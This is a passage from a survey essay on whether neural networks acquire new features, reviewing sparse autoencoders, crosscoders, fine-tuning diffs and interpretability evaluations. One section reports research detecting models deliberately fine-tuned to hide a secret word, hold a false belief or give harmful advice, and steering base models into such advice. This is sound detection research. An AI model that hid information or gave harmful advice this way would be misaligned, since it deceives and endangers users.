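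The researcher answered that ordinary models have the same problem. Fine-tuning can move an elephant direction slightly to reduce interference, and new circuits will then read the new direction while old circuits still read the old one. In both cases, a good interpretability tool should show two circuits that read similar but distinct directions. The shift has a meaning in the attribute model and perhaps none in the ordinary one, but the researcher thought only its size mattered. The shift could well be small, since e and e + γs are only 8° apart if γ is 0.14, like the other weights.

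In response to critics, the researcher also changed the example so that each animal, including the elephant, has a component beyond its attributes. In the new version, the model stores 1,000 animals in 100 dimensions, with fifty for attributes and fifty for a random vector for each animal. Even with this change, any single dictionary would make some of the circuits look extremely complicated.

The two sides seem to be answering different questions. In the original model, fifty attributes describe "elephant" completely, so it isn't a feature primitive, but it is still a compositional unit because some circuits use the combination as one item. The Scrabble case supports the first claim without contradicting the second. As a compromise, one participant suggested using whichever features give the shortest description of each input, so that an ordinary rabbit is just "rabbit" and an especially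 cute one is "rabbit" plus "cute".

### Do larger dictionaries reach the basic units?

If real networks have basic units, a large enough SAE might find them. Leask and colleagues tested this by looking for a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be broken down further. They used eight SAEs of the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs of the larger Gemma 2 2B.

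Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs the activations more accurately, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If accuracy falls, the latent mostly duplicates what the smaller SAE already has, and the experimenters can replace its counterparts there with it. They found latents of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. In some cases, a general latent had split into more specific ones. In others, a latent from the larger SAE resembled several from the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

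For their second method, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents, to see whether those directions are sparse sums. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. They concluded that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

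The Einstein result is a real example of the elephant problem. It shows that the latent's direction shares parts with other directions. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 has circuits that respond to Einstein as a unit, or whether anything specific to Einstein remains after we subtract the parts. The SAE may have learned the combination because it reduces the number of active entries, or the network may use the combination itself.

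### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about finding basic units. The same three researchers proved the bounds on storing features described earlier. Their theory starts from a strict version of linear representation. It postulates M directions, called atoms, such that every activation vector is a sum of at most K of them:

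h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where no weight zᵢ is negative and at most K are above zero. The atoms also have to be different enough that no activation vector has two descriptions of this length. Specifically, there must be a constant γ > 0 such that |Σvᵢaᵢ| ≥ γ|v| for every list v with at most 2K nonzero numbers.

This last requirement keeps "red triangle" off the list if red and triangle are already on it and K is at least 2. If all three were on the list, the same red triangle could be either one atom or the sum of two. In general, no atom can be the sum of up to 2K − 1 other atoms.

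The main theorem also requires that, for every group of K atoms, some inputs activate exactly that group, and that the atoms' strengths vary so much that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all those inputs. With K = 2, red triangles would have to occur with many different ratios of "red" to "triangle". If both features are always 0 or 1, as in the running example, all red triangles have the same vector and one entry could cover them. A model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so it can satisfy the condition only approximately.

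If the data are rich, the atoms are the only exact dictionary with M entries and at most K active at a time. No other exact dictionary can always use fewer than K active entries, and one with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some input. The proof links each atom to the entries that a second dictionary uses to rebuild it. If the second dictionary always uses fewer than 2K entries, every group of atoms is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom can then be matched to a different entry, so the second dictionary has at least M entries.

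Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is now as large as one that contains "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a tree takes two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree", instead of one.

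In this theory, whether something is basic depends partly on how many dictionary entries a description may use. In the elephant model, suppose a dictionary lists all the animals and all fifty attributes, and every input can be described with at most three entries, as in "tiny pink elephant". A dictionary of attributes alone would be much smaller, but describing an elephant would take about fifty entries, far more than twice the limit of three. Animals can therefore qualify as atoms even though each is exactly a sum of attributes. To prove that the dictionary with animals is the only efficient one, though, we would need rich data, including inputs that mix elephants, rabbits and camels in many different proportions.

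### Features that split and return

Nobody knows M for a real model, so researchers have to train dictionaries that are probably too small. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes that no atom always occurs together with another. If a dictionary has m entries and an appropriate sparsity setting, it will approximately include every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

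The guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. Dictionaries trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

To test the theory on real models, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7.

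- For dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents in Google's model and 69.4% in NVIDIA's had matches in all five larger dictionaries. When the experimenters compared when latents were active instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.
- Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched. For the main axes of variation in the same data, the median was 1% and the highest figure was 15%.
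- For three sets of nested categories (letters at the start of a text, places, and species), broad and narrow categories were both easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries.

The last result matters because earlier researchers had found that general features split as dictionaries grow. For example, one latent for base64-encoded text became three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This could mean that larger dictionaries always find smaller pieces and never reach a basic level, but the atomic theory predicts that the general feature will eventually return.

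The feature for the prefix "a" behaved this way in Google's model. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of inputs that activated the best latent for "a".

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs, but their directions still included part of the direction for "a".

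Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one latent for the family learns a blend dominated by "pet". With two latents, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat". Each animal then needs only one active latent, but no latent responds to all pets. With three, it can learn the atoms separately, but each animal then needs two active latents. They call the blends molecules. A molecule can also mix loosely related things. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

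The splitting of "a" disappeared when the experimenters allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one. So at least some splitting comes from a sparsity setting that is too strict. A researcher can make a latent appear or vanish by changing the dictionary, without changing the network.

Even in the atomic theory, a parent's direction isn't always well defined. If atom i is active whenever atom j is, then for any λ ≥ 0,

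zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Both sides give the same activation vector, and each feature is active on the same inputs on both sides, but the child's direction and the parent's values differ. For such families, the theory can be used to identify when a feature is active, but not a unique direction and value for it.

These results are good evidence that SAE latents are more stable than many researchers had thought, but weaker evidence that the latents are atoms. The main axes of variation are a weak baseline, since they must be perpendicular and shift whenever the data change. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model, like those Borobia and colleagues used, would help show how much of the stability comes from the texts. Between the two embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (roughly 8%) had closely matching activations.

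The atomic theory only partly conflicts with the work of Leask and colleagues. Both groups found that small dictionaries miss features. Under the atomic theory, combinations like "Einstein" result from strict sparsity settings or small dictionaries, while Leask and colleagues saw them as a reason to doubt that larger SAEs would find basic units. The atomic theory group studied the output of embedding models, and Leask and colleagues studied a middle layer of GPT-2, so the atomic theory's explanation still needs to be tested on the residual stream of a language model.

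### Words made of several tokens

Language models provide more direct evidence for compositional units, because they often receive a word in pieces. Researchers call joining these pieces detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces research on it to neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined words missing from the model's vocabulary and ordinary words that the experimenters split artificially. The whole word could usually be decoded from the activations at its last piece after three to five layers, though some words took as many as fifteen. The last piece attended unusually strongly to the earlier pieces of its word in the first two layers, and less than usual after that. The paper concludes that the model retrieves the whole word from the weights of its feed-forward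 layers, and that these weights act as an "inner lexicon".

When a combination is just the sum of two stored features, both parts remain readable, as "red" and "triangle" do in (1, 1, 0). But *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that, in two Llama models, information about the individual tokens of a multi-token word or name disappears in early layers at its last position. The paper proposes that the models have an implicit vocabulary that includes words such as "northeastern", names such as "Neil Young" and perhaps idioms. A linear probe can miss information that is still present, so the erasure may be incomplete. Still, a whole that becomes readable as its parts fade is a better candidate for a unit than two features that happen to be active together.

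*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how models assemble a word from its pieces. Attention first writes a signal that depends on the earlier pieces, and a feed-forward layer then combines it with the last piece. The mechanism was similar in twelve models from eight families, and in longer words, information passed through the positions in between. The experiments used only words that also exist as single tokens, so that the assembled word could be compared with the model's own representation of it. It is still unknown whether models use the same mechanism for rare words and technical terms, which have no single token.

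An untrained model has no lexicon, so training must have added these items without changing the model's width. In that sense, a fixed activation space can gain compositional units. However, the studies examined finished models, so they don't show when an item formed or how the model handled the word before the item formed.

Joining pieces also requires keeping track of their order. A plain sum can't do this, just as it can't show which colour goes with which shape when there are two objects. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe one solution, in which a network can multiply two vectors x and y by different matrices A and B before adding them, giving r = Ax + By. With suitable matrices, (x, y) and (y, x) give different vectors, and later layers can still read the features of each member.

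This solution can mislead anyone who counts features. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector y to the current token's vector x, giving x + Ay. If x and y draw on the same m features, an SAE will probably find 2m directions: vᵢ for each feature in the current token and Avᵢ for the same feature in the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. They don't know how common echoes are in real networks, but the structure of attention makes them plausible. So a new latent might represent an old feature in a new position rather than a new concept.

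### New features or derived ones?

A sceptic could accept that a model stores "Libertarian" as one item but deny that the item is new, since the model built it from pieces it already had. Psychologists had the same argument about people. In *The development of features in object concepts* (1998), Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut rejected the common assumption that people recognise objects using a fixed set of features. They distinguished fixed-space learning, in which existing features are enough to describe a new category, from flexible-space learning, in which the learner has to create a feature.

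They argued that any fixed set of features has one of two problems. Large features, such as cones and cylinders, will miss distinctions that some future task requires. Tiny features, such as pixels, can describe any image but won't capture regularities such as symmetry.

Their main evidence came from an experiment by Schyns and Rodet with pictures of "Martian cells". Cells in category X contained a blob x, cells in category Y contained a blob y, and cells in category XY contained the two joined together. One group learned X, then Y, then XY. The other learned XY first. Both groups could classify all three categories reliably, so both could see x and y. The experimenters then showed them cells that contained x and y separately. The group that learned the parts first put these cells in XY, while the group that learned XY first put them in X or Y. Apparently the first group saw the joined blob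 as a conjunction of two features, and the second saw it as a single feature.

One could object that both groups had the same features and gave them different weights. Schyns and colleagues concede that a feature with a weight of zero has the same effect on behaviour as a feature that doesn't exist. But researchers who study artificial networks can inspect the weights, so they can distinguish a network in which no unit responds to red triangles from one in which such a unit exists but later layers give it a weight of zero.

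Several commentaries published with the article argued that the "new" features were only derived. Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks pointed out that people need to create a feature only if no combination of existing features will do. They suggested that the order of learning had led one group to reuse x and y. Adriaan Tijsseling held that evolution supplies a minimal set of primitives and that people build everything else from it. Someone who has never seen the letter A sees three lines, and with practice the letter becomes a feature. This makes recognition faster without increasing what the person can represent.

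In *New features for old* (1998), Cyril Latimer argued that whether a property is derivable depends on how we divide objects into parts. For example, a letter's symmetry doesn't follow from a list of its strokes unless the list includes their positions. Learners might therefore adopt a better decomposition instead of creating a feature. The same applies to networks, where "red triangle" is derived if we start from colours and shapes, and colour itself is derived if we start from pixels.

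Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, separated three things that "not derivable" could mean:

- No computation on the existing features can produce the new one. They called this absurd, since the visual system has to compute every feature from its early representations.
- The new feature isn't a weighted sum of existing ones. They found this interesting but unremarkable, because ordinary neural networks learn such features all the time.
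- The new feature is an abstract property, such as squareness, that no list of particular patterns can define. A pattern that has never reached the eye before may still be a square. They thought this the most interesting meaning, and said that nobody had shown how a system discovers such properties.

Under the middle standard, the vector (1, 1, 0) in the running example isn't new because it is a sum of old features, but a unit that computes AND is new. A stored word would also count as new if a nonlinear layer produced something that the sum of the word's pieces doesn't contain.

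In their reply, Schyns and colleagues accepted that people form some features by chunking, which combines existing features into a single item, but they denied that every feature is built from smaller ones. They compared perception to dough with the shape of a teddy bear pressed into it. Someone could cut around the outline without recognising a head or a leg, and learn to divide the bear into parts later. They regarded pixels as the dough, not as features. On this view, a whole can become a primitive before its parts do, as seems to have happened in the group that learned XY first.

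They also proposed two behavioural signs that a combination has become a unit. People should respond to the whole faster than their responses to its parts would predict, and recognising the whole shouldn't necessarily make the parts easier to recognise. The disappearance of token information in language models is a rough counterpart to the second sign.

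## What do experiments on learning networks show about each reading?

Much of the evidence so far comes from finished models, which can show that a feature exists but not when it first appeared. To find out when, researchers compare a network across pretraining checkpoints (saved copies), before and after fine-tuning, or early and late in a long prompt with its weights frozen. The width stays the same in every comparison below, so none of them can show a new activation dimension. They provide evidence about the other three readings, though it is often less direct than words like "emergent" and "novel" suggest.

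### What would make a feature new?

In full, the six levels of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish are:

1. **Representation:** some decoder predicts the feature from h better than a guess made without h.
2. **Accessibility:** a stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, reads the feature's value to within a stated error.
3. **Identification:** a method recovers the feature's own direction from the activations.
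4. **Functional substitution:** the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces h.
5. **Causal deployment:** changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the explanation predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to.

A higher level doesn't automatically include the lower ones, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a decoder may read a feature's value even if the data can't determine its direction.

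The levels grade the evidence for a feature at one time. Calling the feature new adds the claim that it was absent earlier. To have lacked the feature, an earlier checkpoint must fail even level 1, the weakest level, which means that no decoder can read the feature better than chance. If the checkpoint fails at level 5, the network wasn't yet using the feature, but the feature may already have been readable, like the XORs that probes found with no sign that anything used them. Experimenters can try only some decoders, so they can make absence plausible but not certain.

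### Crosscoders and pretraining

If we train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, nothing guarantees that the latents of one correspond to the latents of another. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints or models at once. Let h_c be the activation vector at checkpoint c. Latent i has a single value,

fᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c eᵢ,c·h_c + bᵢ),

and the crosscoder rebuilds each checkpoint's activations as Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,c plus a constant. The checkpoints share the value fᵢ but have their own vectors eᵢ,c and dᵢ,c. If only the last checkpoint stores a feature, the latent can have a long vector d there and vectors of almost zero length at the earlier checkpoints.

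Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and many public checkpoints. They looked for periods of rapid change in the middle layer's activations and in accuracy on subject–verb agreement (such as choosing "is" or "are"). Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off. Their main crosscoder has 16,384 latents and covers the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Replacing the activations with their crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, which is fairly good evidence at level 4.

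To measure when a latent matters, they estimated how setting it to zero would change

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(right word).

This change is the latent's indirect effect. Its relative indirect effect (RELIE) at one checkpoint is the size of the effect there divided by the sum of the sizes at all three. Some of the latents with large effects were:

| The latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
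|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors of particular words and fragments generally came first, followed by detectors of grammatical classes. New latents kept becoming important between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy barely changed.

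The early checkpoint probably contained information about prepositions but made little use of it for agreement. To a first approximation, setting a latent to zero changes m by −fᵢ(dᵢ,c·g_c), where g_c is the gradient of m with respect to the activations. The effect can therefore grow because the network writes the feature more strongly, which lengthens d, or because later layers become more sensitive to that direction, which changes g. If d stays the same and the sensitivity grows a hundredfold between two checkpoints, the checkpoints' shares will be 0.01 and 0.99. Prepositions are also a short list of words, and probes could detect particular words even in a model with shuffled weights.

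The evidence for a new detector is stronger when a latent depends on context. One latent responded to multi-word nouns in scientific writing, such as "pair correlation function", and had a share of 1.00 at 4 billion tokens and 0.00 at the other two checkpoints. No single word determines whether a phrase is a compound noun, so the network had to combine information from several words upstream of the latent. The latent might also be a compositional unit, but the experiment didn't compare the network's response to the phrase with its responses to the parts. The latent had disappeared by 286 billion tokens, which shows that networks can lose features as well as gain them.

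Bayazit and colleagues also tracked BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Some important early latents worked in only one language, including a detector for main verbs in English. By the last checkpoint, the ten most important latents for agreement in different languages overlapped much more, especially for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. They used one crosscoder for all three checkpoints, so the increase can't come from a change in dictionary size, which can split and merge latents. But the overlap measures which latents matter for each language, so the shared latents may have existed before the model relied on them.

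These results come close to level 5 for the late checkpoints. They fall short because the experimenters estimated most effects from gradients, which they acknowledge don't guarantee causation. The results are weaker evidence of absence at earlier checkpoints, since a low share only indicates that the latent had little effect on agreement at that checkpoint.

A second crosscoder study of pretraining, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that features shared more of a common schedule. It reported that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex patterns appearing later. It also used attribution to link the features' development to task performance. The paper connects this schedule to an earlier account of two-stage learning in transformers, and calls the stages a statistical learning phase and a feature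 learning phase. The method tracks linearly stored features, so it shows when their directions formed, but the detector that computes a feature could be older than the direction that now carries its output.

### False labels in fine-tuned models

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using a crosscoder with 73,728 latents. Each latent has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model. Their relative length gives the score

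Δ = ½(1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|)/max(|d_chat|, |d_base|)),

which is 1 if the base vector is zero and ½ if the two are equally long. Researchers label a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning that the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector. Earlier work had interpreted such latents as concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

This interpretation is unreliable for the original crosscoder, which is trained with an L1 penalty proportional to fᵢ(|d_base| + |d_chat|) to keep its latents sparse. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty creates false labels.

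In **complete shrinkage**, the penalty removes a feature that is weak but present in the base model. Suppose a latent has value 1 when active, and the feature has strength s in a model. If training minimises (s − n)² + 0.4n, the best vector length n is s − 0.2, or zero if s is below 0.2. If the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the vector lengths are 0.8 and zero. The latent's score is exactly 1, even though both models store the feature.

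In **latent decoupling**, both models store the feature, but the crosscoder reconstructs it with a different latent for each model. One shared latent with value α and two vectors of length 1 adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same value and vectors add α + α, which is also 2α. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, which is the accurate description.

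An alternative method, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest latent activations in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length. It favours one shared latent over two separate ones because the number of active latents is limited and a pair counts as two.

To find false labels, Minder and colleagues calculated the scale β at which each latent's chat vector best fits the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the latent explains only the chat model and near 1 if it explains both equally. The table gives the number of false tuned-only labels, those with ν above 0.6.

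| Tuned model | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat, then medical training | 235 of 246 | No labels |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning, then more reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 | No labels |

The 133 remaining latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder are much more likely to be products of fine-tuning. Among the chat-only latents, one responds when the user states something false, and another responds to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

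Minder and colleagues also tested whether such latents affect the chat model's predictions. They added the chat-model contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the real chat model's. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and split them in half. Near the start of responses, adding the top half reduced the difference in predictions by 50%, adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%, and adding the whole dictionary reduced it by 78%. This is level 5 evidence for groups of latents, but the dictionary misses a lot. Over full responses, the whole dictionary reduced the difference by only 59%, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild was at least as informative about the difference.

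### A new direction or a new trigger?

Even a correct tuned-only label doesn't determine which reading of "new" applies. In a simplified case, β is the strength at which a model writes the feature times the fraction of the latent's active inputs on which it does so. Suppose the base and chat models write along the same direction with the same strength, but the base model does this on only a tenth of those inputs. Then ν is 0.1 and the latent counts as chat-specific, although the direction is old and fine-tuning has changed only the detector.

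In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Some pairs were never highly active together, which suggests that the base and chat models store the same concept in the same way but use it on different inputs. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted.

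The zero counts for medical and reasoning training fit the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning barely changes a model's representations, but they may also reflect BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents. BatchTopK favours a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the tuned model alone, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. It could therefore easily miss a small but important change.

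Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder to catch such changes. They reserved 20% of the latents for shared features and left the other 80% free to differ between the two models. Besides rebuilding both models' activations, the crosscoder had to predict the difference between them, h_tuned − h_base, using only the unshared latents. To make the difference easier to find, they generated responses with both models and ran both models on all the responses.

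Kassem and colleagues tested ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a specific odd behaviour, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. In all ten, their method found at least one latent whose examples matched the behaviour and which affected the model's responses. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model. A latent's relative vector length is 0.5 when its vectors in the two copies are equally long, and every unshared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

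Kassem and colleagues also added the latents' directions to the original models' activations, a technique called steering. One tuned model had learned the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when steered along the latent's direction. Steering also made original models give harmful advice. The effect was weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences, where steering mostly made the original model talk more about animals in general.

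These interventions reach level 5 for individual latents, and they locate the change more precisely than the counts do. The original model's later layers could already respond to the direction, so fine-tuning didn't have to create that response. It probably changed when, or how strongly, the network writes along the direction. This could mean that fine-tuning added a new detector. It could also mean that the original model never used the direction, since frozen layers can respond in a specific way to a vector they have never received, as in the experiments with new words. To decide, the experimenters would need to know whether the original model ever writes along the direction on its own, and on which inputs.

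### Intruder dimensions

One result on fine-tuning sounds as if it concerns activation dimensions directly. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA's low-rank updates add what they call intruder dimensions to a model's weight matrices. The term refers to the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

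In piece i, vᵢ is the read vector, uᵢ is the write vector and the singular value σᵢ sets the strength. The write vectors are perpendicular to one another, and the pieces with the largest singular values have the most influence on the matrix. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

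Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, they found intruders after LoRA updates of rank up to at least 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning, even with lenient thresholds of about 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2,048 LoRA update trained on mathematics had no intruders and resembled full fine-tuning. The number of intruders grew with the size of the fine-tuning dataset, then levelled off.

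An intruder dimension doesn't enlarge the activation space. The singular vectors of the original matrix, including those with tiny singular values, already form a complete set of perpendicular axes for the output space, so an intruder is a weighted sum of them. In a space with many dimensions, such a sum can have a small cosine with every axis. The unit vector (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a cosine of 0.58 with each coordinate axis in three dimensions, but the corresponding vector in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each axis.

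This fits the new-direction reading most closely, because the matrix now writes strongly along a mixture it didn't previously favour. But singular vectors describe weights, and the matrix writes along u only when its inputs have a component along v. The direction u may also overlap with features the network already stores. The comparison doesn't identify a function of the input that the intruder represents, so the six levels don't apply to it as a feature.

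When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the intruders' singular values after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. So the intruders cause forgetting and contribute less to the new skill than their size suggests. A large new component in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the network has acquired a useful primitive.

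### Rearranging familiar words without training

Activations can also change in an orderly way while the weights stay frozen. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on in-context learning of representations, assigned familiar words to the points of a graph, such as a ring or a grid, regardless of meaning. A prompt then gave a language model many examples of which words were neighbours. As the prompt grew, the words' representations suddenly reorganised to match the graph.

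The measure of this change is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², summed over neighbouring pairs i and j.

The energy fell as the prompt grew. When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new structure appeared but did not dominate the old one.

Simple mixing of existing vectors could lower the energy too. Suppose words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors eᵢ of length 1, so neighbours are at a squared distance of 2. Now let attention mix each word with its two neighbours:

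hᵢ = ½eᵢ + ¼eᵢ₋₁ + ¼eᵢ₊₁.

The squared distance between neighbours falls to ¼, partly because the vectors are shorter, but even relative to their squared length it falls from 2 to ⅔. Each new vector is a sum of old ones, and neighbours now resemble each other because their sums include some of the same vectors. No unit has started to detect the ring. Real models may do something more complicated, but a fall in energy can't rule out this explanation.

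*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models also had trouble using the rearranged representations. It repeated the task with several models and graphs, including a grid of 25 words, and measured the Dirichlet energy and the correlation between distances in the graph and in the activations. Representations generally came to match the graph as the prompt grew, although for some combinations of model and graph the match appeared early and then got worse.

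The graph's structure is present in the activations at level 1, but the evidence for level 5 is weak. Since the weights are frozen, each unit still computes the same function of the whole prompt. The experiments support the reading that the structure is a temporary arrangement of old features, but they don't show whether the model ever uses that arrangement as a single whole.

### How well do nearly random dictionaries score?

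The crosscoder studies rely on people or language models to describe what latents respond to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much such descriptions and other common scores prove. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions that rebuild the activations stay at random values.
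- In the frozen-encoder version, the vectors that read the activations stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the rebuilding directions.
- In the soft-frozen version, each rebuilding direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. This score measures how accurately a language model, given a description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it. When one latent had to identify a concept, the restricted versions scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 when the experimenters used latents to edit a fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts. The soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained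 SAE of the same type.

"Close to random" can be misleading here, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to rotate by up to 37°, so one that starts perpendicular to a real feature's direction can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. The results therefore don't establish that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the evaluations.

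A simulation tests level 3 more directly, because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well without identifying the directions that produced them.

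Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders. An arbitrary direction would probably fit two versions of a model about equally well, so this problem casts more doubt on the descriptions of latents than on the corrected counts of tuned-only latents. It also means that a convincing label such as "plural nouns for people" is weak evidence without an intervention, and that even successful interventions should be compared with random baselines.

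The table grades each study by the strongest level that its evidence approaches.

| Study | Quantity measured | Reading supported | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | Estimated effect of each latent on agreement at three checkpoints | Features coming into use, with new detectors plausible where context matters | Close to 5 |
| Ge and colleagues | Formation of linear features across pretraining | New directions in use | Close to 5 |
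| Minder and colleagues | Relative vector length, corrected for false labels, and the effect of adding latents | New directions or changed detectors, without separating them | 5, for groups |
| Kassem and colleagues | Differences between models and the effect of steering | Changed writing along directions that existing layers can use | 5 |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues | Similarity of singular vectors before and after fine-tuning | New leading directions in the weights, with no new activation dimension | Not applicable |
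| *ICLR* | Distances between representations of neighbouring words | A temporary arrangement of old features | 1 |
| *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* | The same distances, and whether models can use the arrangement | No new primitive, and little use of the arrangement | 1 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Scores of restricted SAEs and recovery of known directions | None, as this is a control for the other methods | Tests claims at 3 |

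## Do the arguments that networks cannot grow primitives succeed?

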